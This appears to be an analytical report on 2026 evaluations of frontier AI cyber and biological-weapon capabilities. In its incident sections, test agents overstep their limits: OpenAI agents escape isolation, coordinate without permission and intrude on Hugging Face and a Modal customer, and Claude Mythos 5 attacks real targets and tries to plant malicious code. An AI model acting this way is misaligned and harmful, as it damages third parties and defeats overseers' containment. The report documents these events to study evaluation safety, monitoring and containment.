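No amount of elicitation can prove that an ability is absent, but a low score deserves much more trust after testers have tried several methods than after one quick run. The gpt-oss result in cybersecurity is fairly persuasive because the team also tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points.

### The Hugging Face incident

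Thorough elicitation requires a capable model with few restraints, useful tools and plenty of time, which are also the conditions in which a model can do the most harm.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a difficult test of writing exploits. As Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber requests and disabled the classifiers it uses in public products. It intended the agents to stay isolated from the internet and from one another, but they overcame both restrictions. Some looked for solutions to the test on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release carried out most of the intrusion.

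The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The agents also took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal said its own platform was not compromised, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

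METR (2026) and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

The design of the test contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. Testers need hard tasks to find a strong model's limits, but they also need to give the model an acceptable way to stop.

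OpenAI also had software that could read the models' written reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but had not used it in the evaluation. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that estimate has the benefit of hindsight. Testers must remove protections that hide what a model can do, but they have little reason to switch off a monitor that only observes, because it doesn't lower the model's score.

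In a later test based on the incident, OpenAI kept its safeguards in observation-only mode. It used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to check whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging about Astra's behaviour, though it would be weaker evidence if Astra had recognised the test. The test also did not measure whether Astra could carry out such an attack if asked.

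### The UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the models internet access for its July test, in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Some of the developers' safety filters were disabled. The institute ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

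Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on July 28.

The institute accepted some responsibility. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes its acknowledgement that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. Better instructions would help, but testers shouldn't rely on them, because in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when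 asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

The instructions given to a model can also misdescribe its test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Developers evidently can't assume that a test was offline just because they designed it to be. Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth, which it identified in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

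### Containment rules since the incidents

OpenAI's new rules cover both the test environment and the people watching it:

- **Isolation:** OpenAI is moving code that models write into more isolated environments. It has added network controls so that one compromised workload should not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks.
- **Monitoring:** monitors must read the reasoning of any model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above during evaluations with tools.
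- **Pausing:** for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- **Testing the containment:** OpenAI is automating simulated attacks on its own isolation controls.

The Hugging Face intrusion unfolded over days, so a 30-minute limit would probably have helped. That limit may be too slow for faster agents, and OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. For Astra, OpenAI also strengthened protection of the weights and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also promises to recommend security controls to outside testers, who need them because a developer's precautions don't protect a model running in someone else's test environment.

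UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it has reworked its isolation and monitoring. It now says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

Testers also have to protect the versions they create. A helpful-only or fine-tuned model would be especially valuable to a thief because the developer has already removed its safeguards. OpenAI didn't release the fine-tuned weights from the gpt-oss study. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that any internal version riskier than the company's leading public model should have stronger security by default. According to the paper, the leading companies' current security could stop criminal gangs but not states.

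Strict containment makes it harder to elicit a model's full abilities. Real attackers have internet access, so testers who remove it may see less than the model could do with it. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task seems impossible, which should make tests safer but could hide abilities that a more persistent version would show. Testers can reduce the first problem by building realistic networks inside the sealed environment, and the second by testing a version without that training, if the containment is strong enough to hold it.

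## Evidence on cyberattack capability

An attacker breaking into a well-defended organisation has to find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit, and then move through the network to something valuable, preferably without being detected. Most tests of AI models cover only part of that work. This table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of test | What success shows | What it leaves out |
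|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws | The model can produce a working exploit | Finding the flaw; the model may also remember the answer |
| Exploiting recent flaws | The model can do this without having memorised the answer | Finding the flaw, and the rest of the attack |
| Attacking a cyber range | The model can plan and carry out a long attack across a network | Live defenders, real users, and the size of a real company's network |
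| Expert-led work on real software | The model can find and exploit new flaws in products people use | Moving through a network, and a large sample of targets |

### Known flaws

ExploitBench, the public test on which Astra scored 100%, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets the source code, a short description, the patch that fixed the flaw and some debugging tools, but no example exploit. It has five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if it manages to run code of its choice in any of them. Otherwise it earns partial marks for the intermediate steps it reached.

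Astra earned full marks on every flaw within five tries, but a single try may have succeeded much less often. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored 78.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which tabulates OpenAI's figures.

One task shows why OpenAI worried that memorisation had inflated the score. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to run its code. This ability would still help a real attacker against a company that hadn't updated its software, but it wouldn't work on a patched system.

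V8 is also only one part of a browser. Chrome runs web pages inside a *sandbox*, a barrier that isolates their code from the rest of the computer, and an attacker who has exploited V8 usually still has to escape the sandbox.

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, also uses known flaws but has stricter scoring. The updated version that OpenAI used for Astra has 869 tasks, drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. The model has to run its exploit against a separate target, and another AI agent checks that the exploit uses the intended flaw. The model gets no credit for partial progress. Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. Some tasks may be impossible, so 100% might not be achievable. Even so, the ExploitBench result alone would make Astra seem much more reliable at this work than it is.

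### Flaws the model can't have memorised

OpenAI's fresh set consists of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, more than three times GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5%. Memorisation probably explains some of Astra's drop from 100%, but its two scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI describes the newer results as how often the model ran its own code and doesn't mention credit for intermediate steps. The gap between the two models is more informative, because neither could have memorised the answers.

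The two zero-days that Astra found and used during this test are stronger evidence than the score. However, they don't show how often it can find such flaws, and V8 is a single target that security researchers have studied for years.

These figures come from a version that most customers can't use. OpenAI states that the results in its September announcement, including both ExploitBench tests, reflect Daybreak Blue access, which it offers for defensive security work, rather than the default product. noze describes the highest cyber scores less precisely, as measured without production safeguards. An ordinary customer should get less help than these scores suggest, but someone who stole the weights might get more if the tested version lost points by refusing some tasks.

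Two other tests in the system card make memorisation unlikely. Sandbox Bench has 22 tasks based on software similar to what OpenAI uses internally to isolate code and control network traffic. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so they had no published answers to remember. Astra succeeded on 10 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI points out that its real systems have further barriers around each of these programs, so a success here would get an attacker through only the first layer.

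SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program operates without its source code, using 19 programs that the test's developers wrote privately. Astra fully solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability matters because companies rarely publish the source code of commercial software, whereas many exploit tests include the source code.

### Cyber ranges since April 2026

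In a cyber range, the model has to decide what to attack next and recover when something fails. The UK AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that came before Mythos 5, was the first to complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step cyberattack range. In April 2026 the Institute reported that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the original's success rate and completed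 Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
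| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The institute also tracks the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That change raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but the institute's tasks were too easy to measure them properly, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

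### The Zero Energy test

The institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026, with results from its most difficult range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the design.

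The institute deliberately left a route for the model to find in earlier ranges. It left none in Zero Energy, which also follows many of the practices that security professionals recommend, so a model had to find weaknesses that the designers didn't know about.

Testers switched off the cyber safeguards on all three OpenAI models and gave them no internet access. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra from shortly before its November release solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, the Astra model in the earlier tests, solved it in 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

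GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on the Zero Energy range, so its true success rate there is very probably above three in four. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row is *p*^12, which is below 5% for any *p* under about 0.78. The rate could be much lower on a different network.

The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The dollar figures cover only running the model, not what an attacker would spend on choosing a target, hiding evidence of the attack and using what they stole.

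Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute hadn't seen this behavior in its ranges before. The behavior suggests that the models could cope with a network unlike any in their training data, which a high score on tests of known flaws can't establish.

Because of a setup error, the models began with more access to internal systems than the institute intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a network, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. The error didn't make the exercise unrealistic, because real intruders often start from a foothold too, for instance after tricking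 an employee. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, particularly under the condition that a model can carry out new attacks when given only a high-level goal. It has not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the results can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of its rivals.

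### What ranges can't show

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The AI Security Institute says the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. The earlier ranges were even easier. The institute acknowledged that they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models weren't penalized for setting off alerts.

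This is a serious limitation, because a model that can make noisy mistakes for 15 hours has a much easier job than one that a security team might lock out after its first one. Some evidence suggests that Astra is worse at hiding than at breaking in. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, gave it short tasks and found an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks but only 52% in evading detection. The test included only 22 tasks across three subjects, so the difference is suggestive at best.

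Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This could make it harder or easier to attack than a real target, since a larger network has more ways in but takes longer to search. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves the range every time may be capable of considerably more. That is a fair description of the models' technical skill, but it would be misleading about the danger to a company with a good security team, which might stop an attack that succeeded every time in the range.

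Ranges provide even less evidence about physical damage. Cooling Tower comes closest to testing this, and the newer Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. But a simulated control system can't show whether real machinery would break, whether independent safety equipment would shut it down first, or how quickly staff would take over by hand. Industrial sites also differ, so an attacker may need to understand the particular plant as well as its computers.

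OpenAI bases its planning for cyber misuse on three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit in widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Tests on browsers and operating systems are most relevant to the first scenario. For the other two, an assessor must combine evidence about software with judgements about engineering and banking that no current cyber test provides.

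### Real, hardened software

OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could discover and exploit zero-days in widely used products by giving it two targets in a laboratory, a browser and the core of an operating system. Researchers who use AI to look for flaws normally suggest where to look and steer it away from dead ends, but in this test the experts were allowed only to supervise for safety and check the results. Astra had a goal, the source code, standard research tools and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

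- **The browser:** After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.
- **The operating system:** Within 12 hours, Astra had found several new flaws in a hardened configuration and used one to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control of the machine.

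This is the best evidence that Astra can defeat the defences on real products, and the second stage of the browser test makes it much more convincing. The first 29 hours of that test showed only that Astra could break a weakened browser. Still, OpenAI reports one success against each of two targets and no overall success rate. It specifies which tools the model had but not which safeguards were active. It also withheld the products' names because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

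The operating system attack requires an existing account on the machine, so an attacker would first need another way in, perhaps through the browser. Anthropic had already reported a more direct attack, in which Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that gave someone with no account full control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic also described engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. The company doesn't say how often such requests failed, but the example suggests that the person using the model may need very little skill.

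OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work and announced in November 2026, cover far more flaws. An automated system running the model searched the core of Linux, reproduced 1,724 flaws and developed working exploits for 948 of them (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same surrounding software, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Most of the improvement therefore came from the model rather than the tools around it.

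OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the run cost $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 for each flaw exploited, including the cost of writing a patch. A government or a large criminal group could easily afford this. At least ten of the exploitation techniques were previously unknown, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), so the model did more than apply published methods to new flaws.

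The 948 exploits all turn limited access to a machine into full control, so none of them would let an attacker break in from the internet. They come from a version that OpenAI at first gave only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, another of its access programmes for security work. The figure is a good guide to what a specialised model can do without the usual restrictions, but not to what an ordinary subscriber can do with Astra.

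Bot Mutiny points out that all these numbers come from OpenAI's own tests. Software makers provide a partial check, since they have to confirm a flaw before fixing it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 new flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity, and that Mozilla has released fixes.

### Where an outside test disagreed

Irregular tested Astra before its release and got a more mixed result. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, models must find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One allowed anyone to read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system without logging in. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges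 in the hardest category.

OpenAI's experts had reported success against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Different test conditions may explain why Irregular's result differed. Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, up to 64 copies working together and as much as 41 hours on one target. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Either way, Irregular's result is a good reason not to assume that Astra can break every well-protected product.

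In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The higher success rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the labels don't match what is difficult for a model. Evaluators should therefore be careful about assuming that a model can't do a harder task because it failed a supposedly easier one.

Astra solved 9 of Irregular's 10 longer attack scenarios at least once. Its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 9 out of 10 is most relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly, while the average is more relevant if the first failure would alert the target.

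### From tests to real attacks

In response to Zero Energy, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. But the agency also cautioned that the test results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

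The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's security standards. It expects defenders could probably detect such attacks. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy was short enough to start on a Friday evening and finish by Saturday morning, when there may be no staff at work to respond.

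One argument that the danger is overstated is that attacks have not visibly surged. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. He also noted that when models reached real systems during tests over the summer, they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. Advanced exploits may therefore matter less to ordinary victims than the test scores suggest, because many organisations are vulnerable to simpler attacks.

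The lack of a surge is reassuring about the products people could use, but it is much weaker evidence about unmitigated models, because few attackers could have had one as capable as Mythos 5 or Astra. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, and OpenAI had released Astra, with its safeguards on, less than three weeks before Martin's article.

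## Evidence on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

All the evidence on biological and chemical weapons is indirect. Testers can check whether a software exploit works by running it against a copy of the software, but they can't test these weapons that way, because international treaties ban developing them and releasing one would cause the harm that testers want to prevent.

Evaluators use four main substitutes. Knowledge tests show whether a model can answer questions that specialists get wrong, but not whether a person could act on the answers. Harmless substitute tasks show whether the model can do work that resembles one step towards a weapon. In expert probing, specialists work with the model and others grade what they produce, so the result depends heavily on opinion. Only controlled uplift trials directly measure how much a model improves people's performance, and they also have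 to use a harmless task.

Real cases provide little additional evidence so far. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This is a reason to plan for trained people as well as novices, but it doesn't establish how much the model helped or could have helped.

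### Knowledge tests and refusals

OpenAI relied largely on knowledge tests when it decided in September 2026 to treat GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and chemistry. Four tests mainly cover laboratory work that has gone wrong, because OpenAI regards hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting as a major obstacle for would-be attackers. It set the thresholds for three of the tests at about the level that the best fifth of experts reach. The threshold for the test of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work, was the score experts would get by pooling their answers.

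| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it passed the one for tacit knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which makes that score an upper limit on the model's ability. Judging by the difference between the two scores, Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions. If it had done as well on those as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold, but the questions it refused may have been harder.

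SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. Scored this way, Astra got 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. Virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

These results are impressive but only modest evidence that a novice could make a weapon. OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution that laboratory uplift studies might still overturn, and it is considering retiring two of the four tests because models already score near the maximum. It also rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution in 2025, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

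There is even less evidence on chemical weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, and it uses its biology results as indicators for the whole category. Astra's chemical rating therefore depends largely on biology tests.

### Substitute tasks for designing something new

OpenAI's Critical level concerns experts and novel threats, so questions about fixing a failed experiment are of limited use. OpenAI instead asks the model to predict the results of real experiments. In one task, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. In another, it predicts which mutations will appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolves. Three of the four current tasks use unpublished data, so the model can't have memorised their answers.

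Astra fell short of all four thresholds. On the human protein task it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, and on a task about virus shells it scored 0.528, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version on three of the tasks. It did slightly better than the ordinary version on two and slightly worse on the third, so refusals probably didn't lower the ordinary version's scores much.

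The conclusion that Astra is below Critical seems reasonable. Still, OpenAI drew the thresholds partly from a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary, and nobody knows how closely these tasks track the ability to design a dangerous pathogen. Two older tests, which OpenAI is now retiring, had more basic flaws. In one, some interim versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from a label the testers had left in the software. The other graded the model's DNA designs against another program's predictions, so a model could have scored well by copying that program's mistakes.

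SecureBio's results for Astra were uneven. On a test of rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on questions about human pathogens, the two models scored about the same, at 65.9% and 66.5%. Sol was already strong. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it beat every earlier model on three of the tests with OpenAI's content filters off. Astra's clearest gains seem to be in carrying out long computational tasks. None of these scores are for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

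### A randomised trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices in a real biology laboratory. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked their access to AI tools.

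The models ran without their safety classifiers, so they were closer to a model without safeguards, though they may have kept their trained refusals. All participants had a four-hour lesson in using AI models before random assignment.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

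| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with the models divided by the rate without them. The internet group did slightly better on the main outcome, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

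Growing cells was the one task where the models appeared to help. The difference was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among the 128 who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. This evidence is weaker than it looks from the P values, because Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests and looked at several tasks, which gave them several chances to find a difference.

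The models seem to have helped people start the tasks more than finish them. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the group with models. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further.

The models did poorly at helping people assemble DNA, often recommending incorrect sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

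The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board and the researchers consulted it on the design, but it had no authority over the study. The researchers registered the trial before it began and fixed their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, which leaves less room for a sponsor's preferences to affect the result.

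### Which uplift the trial excludes

"No significant difference" is easy to misread as "no uplift". The 95% confidence interval for the main risk ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Taking the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, the success rate with the models could plausibly lie anywhere between:

0.24 × 6.6% ≈ 1.6% and 2.62 × 6.6% ≈ 17%

The trial is therefore good evidence that the models didn't triple novices' success at these tasks, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled it or made novices considerably worse.

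Before the trial, Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. A separate group of specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Both groups greatly overestimated how many novices would finish. But both forecasts implied that the models would slightly more than double the success rate, and a ratio of that size is still inside the trial's interval.

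Because so few people finished, the trial had little chance of detecting moderate uplift. The researchers calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. Modest uplift is probably the best single interpretation of the trial, but this analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

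These results don't transfer easily to the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. Later models might avoid some of the mistakes that held people back in the DNA task. They might also make less difference than their scores suggest, since the 2025 models had already done well on biology tests before this trial. Only another trial could show how much difference later models make.

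The result is also a poor guide to how skilled users would perform. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask why an experiment looks wrong. Someone with months of practice, or a biology degree, might get much more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial was also easier than a real attack, because novices were given a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The completion rates are therefore probably too high for someone working alone in secret. It is less clear whether the ratio between the groups' rates is too high or too low, because a model might help more with planning and organisation than with handling cells.

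### Anthropic's judgements on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, which covers non-novel weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

The judgement on Opus 5.5 continues a precaution that dates from 2025. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert probing, virology tasks and knowledge tests. It couldn't rule out that the model crossed the threshold then in force, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic later treated Claude Opus 5, and then Opus 5.5, as having the capabilities of the current lower level. This evidence is far from showing that a novice could make a weapon with any of these models.

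Opus 4 was also among the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The trial's result isn't a strong reason to relax the precaution, because a doubling of novices' success would be consistent with both the trial's data and Anthropic's caution.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2 comes largely from experts. Anthropic had teams use the model on two substitute problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other involving rare earths. Graders then rated their reports. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main findings:

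- Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without Mythos 5.2. The corresponding figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report, for this model or any before it, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model was good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited work of little relevance.

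The first two findings suggest a large saving of time. If a working day is eight hours, Mythos 5.2 let people do in two days what would otherwise have taken them fifteen. But both findings are opinions, with no comparison group to check them against. Hong and colleagues' trial gives a reason to be wary of such opinions. During the trial, people without AI models became more convinced that the models would have helped, while people who had them became less convinced.

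The low feasibility scores are the better reason to place the model below the higher threshold, which is about replacing scarce experts, because a team that gets an unworkable plan sooner still needs someone who can see what is wrong with it. Specialists in the relevant viruses submitted the best report, which supports this view, though it is only one example. However, the teams had trouble with the software around the model, so better tools might have produced better reports.

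Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision and thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement put the model over the threshold, but he objects to the method. Each new model scores somewhat higher than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the increase is enough, without having said what score would be enough. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that still limit these models, and he isn't convinced that the tests would reveal the change in advance.

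This objection is serious because the exercise measures only what particular teams managed with the tools they had. If the main weakness is poor judgement about which ideas will work, a better method of checking ideas could remove it quickly, perhaps without any new model. A score of 3 out of 10 shows that the teams hadn't found such a method, but gives little idea of how close anyone is to finding one. Repeating the exercise with better tools and more practised teams would help, though it couldn't cover methods nobody has thought of.

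Automated tests could be run more often, but Anthropic has few relevant to the higher threshold. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the assessment depended mostly on exercises with people. As far as the group knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8.

A model below the threshold can still be harmful. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold in June, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

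### Nuclear weapons and classified tests

Testing an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons is difficult because the people who know the right answers can't share them. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces it. A company that wrote realistic questions and graded the answers would need staff with security clearances, and might create classified material in the process.

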